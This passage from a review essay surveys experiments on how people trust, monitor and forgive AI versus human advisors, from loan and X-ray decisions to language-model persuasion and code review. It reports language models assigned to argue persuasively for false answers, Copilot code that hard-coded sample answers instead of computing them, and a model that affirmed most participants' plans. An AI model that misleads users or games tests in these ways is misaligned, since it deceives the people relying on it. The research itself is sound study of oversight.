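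Excluding these 77 people is reasonable in a study of forgiveness, since they may not have noticed the error. But they may be the most interesting people in the sample for studying monitoring, because they accepted an answer that the evidence on their screens plainly contradicted. Two thirds of participants had a machine, so chance predicts that about 51 of the 77 did. If people watch machines more closely, the number should be lower, but the article doesn't break the 77 down by source.

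Even that count would be an imperfect test, because someone can check the advice, see that it looks wrong and defer to it anyway, especially if it comes from a colleague said to have years of experience. Measuring how long participants looked at the case after the recommendation appeared would help to distinguish deference from a failure to check.

### Why trust the colleague more?

In the loan experiment, participants expected all three sources to be about equally reliable, so expected accuracy doesn't seem to explain why they trusted the human more. By the benchmark from the first section, these expectations gave them no reason to check the machines more than the human.

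Participants also underestimated how reliable their sources were. Their average estimates were about 85% for loans, 77% for X-rays and 75% for the plant, while the true figure was 90% for those who had seen a mistake and 100% for the rest. Even people who had received only correct loan recommendations estimated reliability at 86%, below the 90% stated in their instructions. These estimates don't fit well with a belief that machines rarely make mistakes.

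This may be partly because participants got no feedback on their ten decisions. It is hard to judge by eye what percentage of an image is orange, so someone who sees 40% when the source correctly reports 30% may think the source made an error. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people judged the source by how hard the task seemed to them, and the estimates were lowest in the two image tasks.

A single question about trust also leaves it unclear what people had in mind. Rieger and colleagues repeated part of the X-ray experiment with a widely used trust questionnaire and found the same order, and the two measures correlated at .84. Roesler, Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Trust towards human vs. automated agents*, measured performance, utility, purpose and transparency separately. In their experiment with 181 participants, having a human instead of a decision support system mainly affected ratings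 of performance. Answers to a single trust question were most closely related to performance and utility.

So the colleague's lead probably has more to do with how good people thought he was at the job than with his intentions. This is hard to reconcile with the equal reliability estimates for loans. Perhaps people gave him credit for something that a percentage doesn't capture, such as noticing when an applicant's circumstances are unusual.

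Perceived responsibility may also explain why people trusted the human more. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the source took responsibility for its actions. In the loan experiment the human scored 5.08, the AI 3.66 and the decision support system 3.40, and the gap was wider for X-rays. These ratings fit the suggestion in the first section that operators feel more responsible when their partner is a machine, but participants rated the source's responsibility, not their own. Someone can think a colleague is responsible for his advice and still feel fully responsible for the loan.

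### When participants imagined being assessed

The preference reversed when participants imagined being assessed themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to have their own loan application judged was 3.93 for the decision support system, 3.68 for the AI and 2.79 for the human. For X-rays, the decision support system (3.10) again scored significantly higher than the human (2.19), but the AI (2.35) did not. In the plant experiment, participants imagined living near a storage site for the containers and preferred the AI (3.30) to the human (2.35).

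Rieger and colleagues think that people being judged want consistency and no personal bias, and expect both from a machine. The same people trusted the human more as an advisor, so a general liking for humans can't explain the trust ratings.

All of these averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants were reluctant to let any of the sources judge them, and most reluctant about the human. The wording may have contributed to the reversal, because participants were asked about being judged *exclusively* by the source. Unlike an operator with a colleague who seems prejudiced, an applicant can't overrule the only person deciding her case. To isolate the change of perspective, researchers could ask applicants whether they would want a bank clerk to consult an AI or an experienced colleague before deciding.

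### Doubts about the human colleague

The experiments compared machines with an expert human colleague. All three sources had the same stated reliability, but only the colleague could judge what mattered in each case. Rieger and colleagues defend using an expert by arguing that, in real work, support is more likely to come from an expert than a novice. That is a good reason to care about the result, but the experiments don't show whether people preferred the colleague for being human or for being an expert.

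Participants may also have doubted that the colleague existed. He supposedly evaluated each case in the five seconds before participants could ask for his recommendation. For the attention check, they had to identify their source and one of its characteristics, which tests whether they had read the description but not whether they believed it. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that earlier studies share it.

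Doubt that the colleague was human can't easily explain why participants trusted him more, since people who took him for a program should have rated him like one. But it could hide a difference in forgiveness. Suppose an error lowers trust in a machine by six points more than it lowers trust in a person, but half of the participants think the colleague is a program. The measured difference would then be only three points, far too small for these experiments to detect.

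### The follow-up with an expert, a novice and an AI

Rieger and colleagues published a follow-up in 2024 meant to explain why their results disagreed with the older ones. In an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, each participant had support from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. For every participant, the support was perfect at first, then made errors, then became perfect again. This improves on the earlier design because the researchers could follow the same people as their trust fell and recovered.

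People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice (see the section on pedigree), and they ranked the three in the same order for reliability. The choice of human advisor therefore probably explains much of the disagreement about whom people trust more at the start.

Trust ratings, behaviour and perceived reliability all rose during the perfect phase, fell when the errors came and recovered afterwards. Forgiveness did not differ between the three sources. The summary of the findings ranks the expert above the AI and the AI above the novice for trust ratings and perceived reliability, but gives no ranking for behaviour. The experiment's evidence that people feel less trust in an AI than in an expert is therefore stronger than its evidence that they follow the AI less.

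The equal forgiveness also conflicts with Spain's reading of the earlier luggage-screening experiment, that participants forgave novices more readily than experts. But each source in that experiment kept the same accuracy for 200 trials, so participants saw no period of perfect performance before or after the errors.

Related experiments on personnel decisions mostly agree with the Berlin results. Roesler, Rieger and Langer (2024) again found that participants rating job applicants trusted human support more than AI support. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) describes an experiment on personnel selection and bonus payments in which people trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but trusted a combination of human and machine about as much as a human alone. Some participants received a preselection made up mostly of men, a sign of possible bias, but their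 reactions did not depend on who or what had made it.

### What is left of the perfect automation schema

These experiments suggest that people hold the schema's high expectation of machines only in particular comparisons. They may well expect more of a detector than of a student who has never looked for camouflaged soldiers, but they don't generally expect more of a machine than of an expert.

The sharp loss of trust after an error is harder to dismiss, because Prahl and Van Swol found that people reduced their reliance on a computer more than on a human, even when the advice was identical. In Huber and colleagues' studies, all-or-none thinkers tended to lose more trust after errors. If such people are a minority, their reaction might not show up in the Berlin averages but could still matter a great deal to an employer who hires one.

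Other evidence shows a difference in the opposite direction. In *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making* (Kim and Park, 2024), 157 people forecast a stock price before and after receiving advice in each of 30 rounds. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an AI and others from a human expert. In the 17th round the price jumped. For some participants this was a single outlier, while for others the price stayed at a new level.

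Participants had reported similar trust in AI and human experts beforehand. Kim and Park measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. After the jump, reliance fell more when the price stayed at the new level than when the jump was an outlier, and it fell more for the human expert than for the AI. The test was longer than the Berlin experiments, with 16 rounds before the jump and 13 after it, and it measured behaviour directly.

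The belief that humans learn from their mistakes could explain why people were harsher with the computer in one forecasting experiment and with the human in another. After a single error, that belief is a reason to give a person another chance. But when the price has settled at a new level, an advisor who fails to adjust will keep being wrong, and people who expected the human to adapt have more reason to be disappointed. Kim and Park similarly argue that people hold a human expert responsible for failing to adapt, but attribute an AI's failure to the limits of the system.

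This explanation is speculative, since the two experiments also differed in their tasks and incentives. An experimenter could test it by having a "person" and a "computer" make the same mistake up to five times in a row and measuring reliance after each one. If the explanation is right, reliance on the person should fall less than reliance on the computer after the first mistake, but more by the fifth.

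## Language models and people as advisors in conversation

Most advisors in the experiments above gave a number or a verdict, and nobody could ask them to defend it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give reasons and answer objections. This could make its errors easier to notice if false claims can be defended only with bad arguments, or harder to notice if the model can argue well for any claim.

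Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how reliance on such an advisor changes over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (forwards). Students in the first experiment got only 49% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to defend, which was correct in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the advisor's answer.

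### Five conversations, with and without feedback

In the third of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answer after each round or to get no feedback. About half the students talked with the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the rest saw only its answer. For the last round, the researchers chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always defended a false answer.

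Two earlier experiments, one with feedback and one without, ended instead with a question the student was unsure about, and the model was correct about half the time. The table shows how often students switched to the model's answer in the last round, depending on its record in the first four rounds.

| Last round | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
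|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of a right answer, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Sure of a right answer, model's answer only | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |
| Unsure, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed a model with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right. That difference is not significant (p = .351), so it shows only that students failed to tell the two models apart, not that they preferred the bad one.

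In the first two rows, every student who followed the model gave up a correct answer. The 67% therefore measures a harm caused by justified trust. Receiving four pieces of good advice, each confirmed, made students easier to mislead on the fifth.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the results for questions students were unsure about, where the model persuaded about 90% of them without any feedback, leaving little room for improvement. It fits less well where students were confident, because there the model with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students who knew about the record and 38% of those who didn't. That difference is hard to attribute to chance. Feedback seems to have raised reliance on the good model as well as lowering it on the bad one.

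### Why unnoticed errors cannot be forgiven

Students who follow a model after it gives four wrong answers may not have known the answers were wrong, so following it does not necessarily show forgiveness.

The design made the errors especially hard to see. Of the four questions in the early rounds, each student had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The model that was always wrong agreed with her on the two she had got wrong and disagreed on the two she had got right. The model that was always right did the reverse. If she judged either model by her own answers, she would count two right and two wrong, but with feedback she would count four wrong for one model and none for the other.

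Students resisted some of the false claims. When the model disagreed with them in the early rounds and they got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Students who saw only its answer showed no such difference (25% and 32%), so the conversation seems to have helped students catch errors on subjects they felt sure about. Yet the always-wrong model was no less persuasive in the last round.

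This may not be forgiveness. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. The researchers could have tested this by asking students, after each conversation, how likely it was that the advisor had been wrong. A student who was certain of the error and relied on the model as much as before would have forgiven it, while one who thought the chance was 50% would have been unsure.

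People who form a lower opinion of an advisor may still follow it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that changes a person's stated belief about an AI too little or not at all from feedback that changes the belief but not reliance. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students showed a similar pattern without feedback. Asked to rate how often the advisor had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right model 3.0 and the always-wrong model 4.0, but followed both about equally.

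### People in the advisor's place

Unlike the work described above, Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared a machine with a person. They recruited adults online and paired some with a language model, this time GPT-5, and others with another participant. The human advisors had just answered the same questions. Like the model, they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, which meant arguing against their own first answer in 48% of conversations. Everyone receiving advice got feedback. The advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

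Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, the gap was wider, at 83% for the model and 50% for the human.

The next table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer when the two disagreed. A good record raised this rate only for the model. The first column includes only advisors that were later right half the time, because their first answers could be true or false, like the answers in the last conversation.

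| Advisor | First conversation | Last, after two errors in four | Last, after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Human | 50% | 45% | 51% |

Participants' reliance on the model fell by 19 percentage points after a mixed record, while their reliance on the human fell by 5. This seems to match the older claim that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

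But participants also gave the human almost no credit for being right, which forgiveness would not explain. They seem to have paid little attention to his record when deciding what to do, even though they knew about it. On the scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often he had been wrong at 4.0 after a mixed record and 2.8 after a perfect one, about the same as for the model (4.0 and 2.4). A perfect record raised their stated willingness to follow the model in a real situation from 4.0 to 5.4, but only from 3.8 to 4.3 for the human.

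The human advisors also had no special knowledge of the questions, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a human expert. Rieger and colleagues' participants trusted a human expert more than an AI.

### The advisor's identity and its arguments

Jones and colleagues told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor", who might not always be correct. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they had been talking to an AI. The results for human advisors therefore only partly show how participants react to an advisor they believe is human.

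This confusion allows a rough test of whether the model persuaded more people because they took it for a machine. If so, human advisors should have done better with participants who took them for machines than with those who did not. They persuaded 51% of one group and 47% of the other, which is not a significant difference (p = .64). However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and an advisor's style may have affected both whether participants took him for a machine and how far they believed him.

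A typical message from the model was about four times as long as one from a person. The model used mathematics in 59% of conversations, and people in 13%. Even when defending the right answer, people made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One person claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". An advisor who argues like that may not seem worth following next time, even after turning out to be right, which could explain why a perfect record helped human advisors so little.

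The results for students who saw the model's answer without reasons are more evidence that arguments matter. These students knew the answer came from an AI, but only 17% switched in the last round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Knowing that the advisor was a machine was not enough to produce the high persuasion rates.

Other researchers have kept the advice the same and changed only the label. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), whose participants stated a belief, received advice labelled as human or AI, and stated their belief again. They changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels. Labels can affect ratings more. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher with an expert label than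 with no label. Claimed expertise improved their opinion of the advice, but this doesn't show that they would follow it more.

The model's lead in the first conversation is therefore probably due more to what it wrote than to its being a machine. The reason its record mattered more is less clear. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think machines behave more consistently than humans, and so treat a machine's past accuracy as a better guide to its next answer. An experimenter could test this by showing participants the same written arguments, with the same errors, under a human or an AI label. Prahl and Van Swol did this with numerical forecasts and found that reliance fell more steeply for the computer, but an argument gives people much more to judge than a number does.

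### After participants catch a false claim

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found a similar difference in reactions to error. The researchers paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and paid human persuaders for persuading them to choose an assigned answer. Other quiz takers talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

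Claude's persuasion rate started about 13 percentage points above the human rate and fell by about one point per question, while the human rate stayed level. Claude repeated its rhetorical patterns more than the human persuaders did, but people growing tired of its style can't fully explain the fall, which was concentrated in questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues also looked at participants who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while their partner argued for the wrong one, and so had presumably caught a false claim. Their later agreement with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For human persuaders, the figures were 59.1% and 60.0%, which did not differ significantly. The analysis was exploratory. People who resist one argument may be more stubborn in general, but that should have lowered agreement with the human persuaders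 too.

In both experiments, people reacted more strongly to the machine's errors than to the person's, but this only reduced or erased the machine's initial advantage. After a caught falsehood, people agreed with Claude about as often as with a human, and after two errors in four, they still followed GPT-5 slightly more often than a person with the same record. In the forecasting studies on algorithm aversion, by contrast, most people who had seen the statistical model err bet on the human.

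The older claim needs changing for advisors like these. People rely heavily on the machine at first. If they learn of its errors, they withdraw some of that reliance faster than they would from a person, but without that feedback they may go on following it however often it is wrong. This dependence on feedback is a serious limitation outside the laboratory, because people often consult language models about things they don't know, and may find out the right answer late or never.

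Even when people learn about the errors, they may not know what caused them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen the model proved wrong four times thought it was about as likely to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9 out of 7) as to have made mistakes (5.7). The cause matters for forgiveness because a person might excuse a mistake but not a deception.

### Better-liked advice with no effect on donations

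Higher trust in a language model does not necessarily lead to different decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a language model, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of advisor they had.

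Participants rated the model as more trustworthy than the human (5.64 and 4.35 out of 7), and its advice as better. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences in giving was significant.

When advisors suggested an amount, the model's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so a participant who followed every suggestion would have given about the same with either. Similar donations therefore don't show that people ignored the advisor they trusted more. The model also affirmed what the participant already planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so its suggestions in conversation apparently adapted to the participant.

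There was also no correct donation, so participants had no error to discover or forgive. The experiment does show that telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't necessarily make them distrust it. But it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice, because the model wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors. Although the instructions were truthful, only 64% of participants with a human advisor believed they had one.

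### Questions as a way of checking

Neither of the 2026 experiments recorded how closely participants watched their advisors, but both saved the conversations. A participant who asks for evidence or tests an argument with a counterexample is at least partly checking the advice. Jones and colleagues found this kind of probing in 51% of conversations with a model and 42% of those with a person. Maier and colleagues' participants also asked more factual questions of the model than of a person.

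This weakly supports the idea that people monitor machines more closely. The 51% includes the student experiments, which had no human advisors, so the two groups differ in more than their advisor. People may also ask a model more because it gives fuller answers. And questioning the advisor is a limited check on its advice, since the answer comes from the same source.

Participants could have checked the advice better by looking up the answer, but Jones and colleagues told them not to and excluded those who admitted consulting outside sources, including 17 people in the third experiment. These exclusions were necessary to measure persuasion, but they removed some of the participants who monitored the advisor most closely.

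### An AI that corrects a human advisor

An AI can also check a human advisor's work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants play a student planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In half of the conditions, the advisor missed that one of the courses was invalid. She then found the mistake herself in a rule book, found it by asking an AI to check, or had an AI flag it automatically. The student always ended up with a valid schedule.

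The mistake still lowered trust in the advisor even though it did no harm, as in the pasteurisation plant. Without an AI, participants rated her trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 if she had made the mistake and 85 if she had not. When she asked the AI to check, the ratings were 67 and 83. Participants were also less willing to use her again after the mistake.

Trust in the AI, however, did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants still held the advisor responsible for the outcome, though they did not ask participants about responsibility directly. A simpler explanation is that people already expected the AI to be accurate, so one more correct answer gave them little reason to trust it more. In the worked example from the soldier task, a correct first verdict would raise the student's estimate of the machine's accuracy by only two percentage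 points.

On average, participants had not forgiven the advisor by the time they filled in the questionnaire, since a gap of around 20 points is not small. Each participant went through only one session, so it is unknown whether the gap would have been short-lived. The ratings also varied more after a mistake, so some participants may have forgiven her while others judged her harshly.

Having an AI catch the mistake might have reduced its effect on willingness to use the advisor again. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness was 2.0 points lower when the user found the mistake herself, 1.2 lower when she had asked the AI to check, and 0.6 lower when the AI flagged it automatically. But the differences between these drops were not significant, and the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

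This order is surprising given *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), in which a chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own error, but not when a web page or another chatbot corrected it. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty. The human advisor who found her own mistake got no obvious benefit of that kind. Perhaps people expect a professional to check the rule book before approving a course, and so give her little credit for checking it afterwards.

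The AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have forgiven it less readily than they forgave the advisor. To test that, the researchers would need to add sessions in which the AI approves the invalid course and the advisor catches the mistake.

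## Reviewing code labelled as written by a person or by AI

In the course-planning experiment, an AI checked a person's work. At software companies, a person now often checks code written by an AI. Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as a "pull request". A colleague reviews it and then approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. The reviewer can monitor the code by reading it, running it, studying the results of automated tests or asking the author to explain it.

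Code also allows a direct test of whether people watch automated aids more closely than human advisors, because readers often can't tell who wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people AI-written code without saying where it came from, and 11 did not notice that an AI had written it. An experimenter can therefore show two people the same code, tell only one of them that an AI wrote it, and record where each looks, how long they take and how many faults they find.

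These measures can disagree. Suppose a change contains ten faults, six visible in the code and four that appear only when the program runs. A reviewer finds three of the visible faults on her first reading. If she rereads the code, she may find one or two more, or none if she missed the rest because she doesn't know the library they involve. If she runs the program instead, she might find all four runtime faults. An eye tracker would record extra time on the code only if she rereads it, even though running the program helps her more.

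### Longer looks at the same code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The files came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, to make sure people had written them. The researchers then added faults, such as a call to the wrong function.

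In two of the four files, a label attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool. The label also gave the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the passage was highlighted. Other participants saw the same passages without a label. Everyone had read that their company allowed AI-generated code only if programmers labelled it, so they had reason to think that people had written the unlabelled code.

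Khojah and colleagues used two measures of gaze. The first was total fixation time, which shows how long someone spent on a passage. A fixation is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one point. The second was the length of saccades, the eye's jumps from one fixation to the next. They treated this as a measure of thoroughness because shorter saccades suggest reading line by line rather than skimming.

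Participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written. The statistical model's main estimate corresponds to roughly 39% more fixation time, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and 5 seconds (33%) on a complicated 6-line passage, but made no meaningful difference on very short ones. Saccade length hardly changed, with an interval from 7% shorter to 11% longer. Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers spent more time on the AI-labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

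That conclusion asks a lot of saccade length. Suppose a reviewer reads a passage with 100 fixations of 250 milliseconds each, spaced 100 pixels apart, for a total of 25 seconds. The label could raise this to 40 seconds in at least two ways:

- She goes back over part of the passage, adding 60 more fixations of the same length and spacing.
- She makes the same 100 fixations but rests for 400 milliseconds on each.

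Most people would say that a reviewer who rereads more than half of a passage has checked it more thoroughly, but her average saccade is about 100 pixels whether or not she rereads. The saccade result is therefore evidence against a switch from skimming to close reading, but not against rereading. One developer in the experiment spent about two minutes on the first labelled passage in a file and later returned to the second. Longer fixations are harder to interpret, because a reviewer could be thinking harder about the code or just be confused by it.

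We also don't know whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and did not count the faults they found. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But finding a bug is also a reason to keep looking at it, so the correlation doesn't show that looking longer helps people find more bugs.

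### What the label added besides an author

The labelled passages had a different supposed author from the unlabelled ones, but they were also highlighted and came with a prompt. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as documentation and read it before the code. Others treated it as a specification and looked back and forth to check that the code matched it. People would probably also spend longer on a colleague's code if it came with a specification.

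A fairer comparison would also highlight the human passages and give them a header of the same size, with a programmer's name and the task she had received. If reviewers still looked longer at the AI passages, the prompt and the highlighting could not be the reason.

According to the first section, if the extra watching depends on what an error reveals about the source, it should begin only after a mistake. Participants in this experiment had never used CodeForgeAI, and having already seen labelled code made no credible difference to how long they looked, so they did not need to see this tool fail before watching it more closely. But many already mistrusted language models, often because of past experience, and may have learned to be wary from other tools' mistakes.

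An earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues (2020) compared human and machine labels directly. According to Tang and colleagues, automatic repair tools had produced all the code changes, but the experimenters presented some as human work. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written the change, again with no significant difference in saccades. It is unclear whether this shift counts as watching more closely, because a reviewer who reads the tests carefully may be checking the machine's work in the most useful way or may be relying on the tests instead of checking it herself.

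Labels can also affect how reviewers divide their attention when both supposed authors are human. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six changes to a Java program, supposedly written by a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a less experienced one paid $40. The students divided their attention differently depending on the supposed author, but their performance did not differ significantly. So if reviewers look at code differently when it is labelled as AI-written, that does not by itself show that people respond to machines in a special way. They may be responding to what they think the author is good at, as with the expert and novice labels in the luggage-screening experiments.

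### What reviewers thought they were doing

In interviews after Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said that the label had not changed their approach. One software engineer had soon decided that "it's all code". Yet even participants who reported no change tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. Many others said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the saccade data did not support this. With interviews alone, the researchers could therefore have underestimated the label's effect on some people and overestimated it on others. The students in Yabesi and colleagues' study also said that the author's experience had not influenced their judgements.

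The other 12 participants said they had looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more tended to check whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the program, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the code's logic. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, but still spent more time on the files with labelled code. The airline pilots in the first section also trusted a machine and paid close attention to its work.

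A game developer described a difference closer to forgiveness. If a person had written strangely complex code, the developer would assume that "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same complexity in an AI's code would just look strange. A reviewer who thinks this way gives the human author the benefit of the doubt before deciding whether there is an error. None of these experiments measured forgiveness itself, which would require seeing how reviewers treated an author's next change after finding a mistake in the last one.

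A reviewer who gives a human author the benefit of the doubt could also miss faults, because she may assume that an odd line has a purpose and not investigate it. An AI label would then help by making her less likely to assume this, even if she spent no more time on the code.

### Knowing the source and fixing more bugs

Tang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether the label improves detection. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three Java tasks: finding a path through a grid, building a calculator and managing a zoo. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written parts of each program, and those parts contained 12 bugs in total. The researchers told half the participants that the code came from Copilot and the others nothing about its origin. Everyone could use Copilot while repairing the code.

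The informed group had a higher success rate on 8 of the bugs, the same rate on 3 and a lower rate on 1. On average, informed participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the others fixed 44.6% (p = .042), a difference of about one and a half bugs per person.

| Average per task | Told about Copilot | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in fixations | 254.3 s | 206.7 s | .050 |
| Time reading the task instructions | 48.6 s | 67.4 s | .029 |
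| Searches and jumps to trace how the code fits together | 4.6 | 2.8 | .078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | .093 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | .042 |

The informed group thus seems to have looked longer, checked in different ways and fixed more bugs. The evidence is weaker for the separate behaviours than for the overall success rate, because the differences in code tracing and Copilot use were not significant at the usual .05 level. The researchers also tested many behaviours, so one or two could have differed by chance. With 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers could raise the success rate on many bugs at once, so the count of 8, 3 and 1 is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be.

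The informed participants fixed 29% more bugs than the other group and spent 23% more time in fixations. Their rates were similar, at about 0.54 and 0.52 bugs per minute of fixation, so the extra looking could account for nearly all of the improvement. But if people find the easy bugs first, the informed group would have had to search better to keep up the same rate for longer.

Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code could have helped participants find mistakes, because they would have known what kind to expect. Copilot had written code that gave a lion feathers, and its path-finding program contained the answers to the sample problems instead of calculating them. One participant at first thought the numbers had "some special meanings". Someone who knows an AI wrote the program may drop that idea sooner.

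The extra use of Copilot suggests another explanation. Participants had to find and repair the bugs, and the success rate doesn't separate the two. Those who knew Copilot had written the code may have been quicker to ask it for a new version. They could then have fixed more bugs without being better at detecting them.

The experiment compared an AI label with no label, so the uninformed group did not necessarily think that a person had written the code. Many probably did, since most of them did not realise that an AI had written it. But a human label might have had its own effect. Participants told that an inexperienced student wrote the program might have searched it just as hard as those told that an AI did.

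### Accepting and rejecting changes

If reviewers catch more faults in code they think an AI wrote, they should accept fewer bad changes. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested this with 385 participants, who reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision to the code. The researchers labelled the revision as human or AI work, and varied whether the surrounding code was simple or complex and whether the revision was correct. This let them distinguish reviewers who reject bad code from those who reject anything labelled as AI work.

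The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the evidence did not show that this effect depended on the label.

This is a stronger test of labels than Tang and colleagues' in that it had many more participants and used a human label. But it could easily have missed a difference in acceptance of less than about ten percentage points, if half of the participants saw each label and each participant made one decision. For incorrect revisions alone, the smallest detectable difference would be larger.

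The result also doesn't contradict the extra looking time in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, because a reviewer can spend another 15 seconds on a passage and reach the same decision. The effects of complexity are more worrying in combination. The AI label added the most time on complicated code, and Singh and colleagues' participants also accepted more incorrect revisions when code was complicated. Reviewers may need far more than a few extra seconds to find the faults in such code.

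Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind the verification model in the first section, did find a difference in acceptance. They recorded the gaze and brain activity of 37 students reviewing code changes supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students accepted machine-labelled changes less often, but that the association was small. The supposed machine was an automatic repair tool that predated the spread of large language models, so reviewers might have different expectations of AI today.

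Reviewers might accept fewer changes labelled as AI-written because they check them more closely, or only because they think less of the source. A label improves detection only if it increases rejections of bad changes more than rejections of good ones. Suppose half of the changes are bad, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. If an AI label raises both figures by ten percentage points, she catches more bad changes but also rejects more good ones. She still judges 70% of all changes correctly, so she is no better at telling good from bad.

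### What reviewers say they demand of AI

Surveys of practitioners suggest much larger differences than these experiments do. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about code changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Overall, 64.9% initially trusted the AI's changes less than people's, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI's more.

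| Share of respondents who reported | Change by a person | Change by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Blocking approval if they could not resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approving but recording the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Approving once they had reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approving once tests covered the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
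| Running or inspecting tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Asking for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Simulating the logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Rewriting some of the logic themselves | 11.1% | 20.5% |

A reviewer can block a change without checking it more closely. If she can't resolve a doubt, she may block the change immediately and leave the author to investigate. She then relies on the source less, but she may also have checked less than a reviewer who spends an hour settling the same doubt.

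Respondents did not report using a wider range of checks on AI-written code. Asked how they verify difficult logic, 21.8% selected more methods for AI-written code than for human-written code, 48.7% selected the same number and 29.5% selected fewer. The number of methods is a poor measure of effort, since someone who rewrites the logic instead of asking the author questions still uses one method but does much more work.

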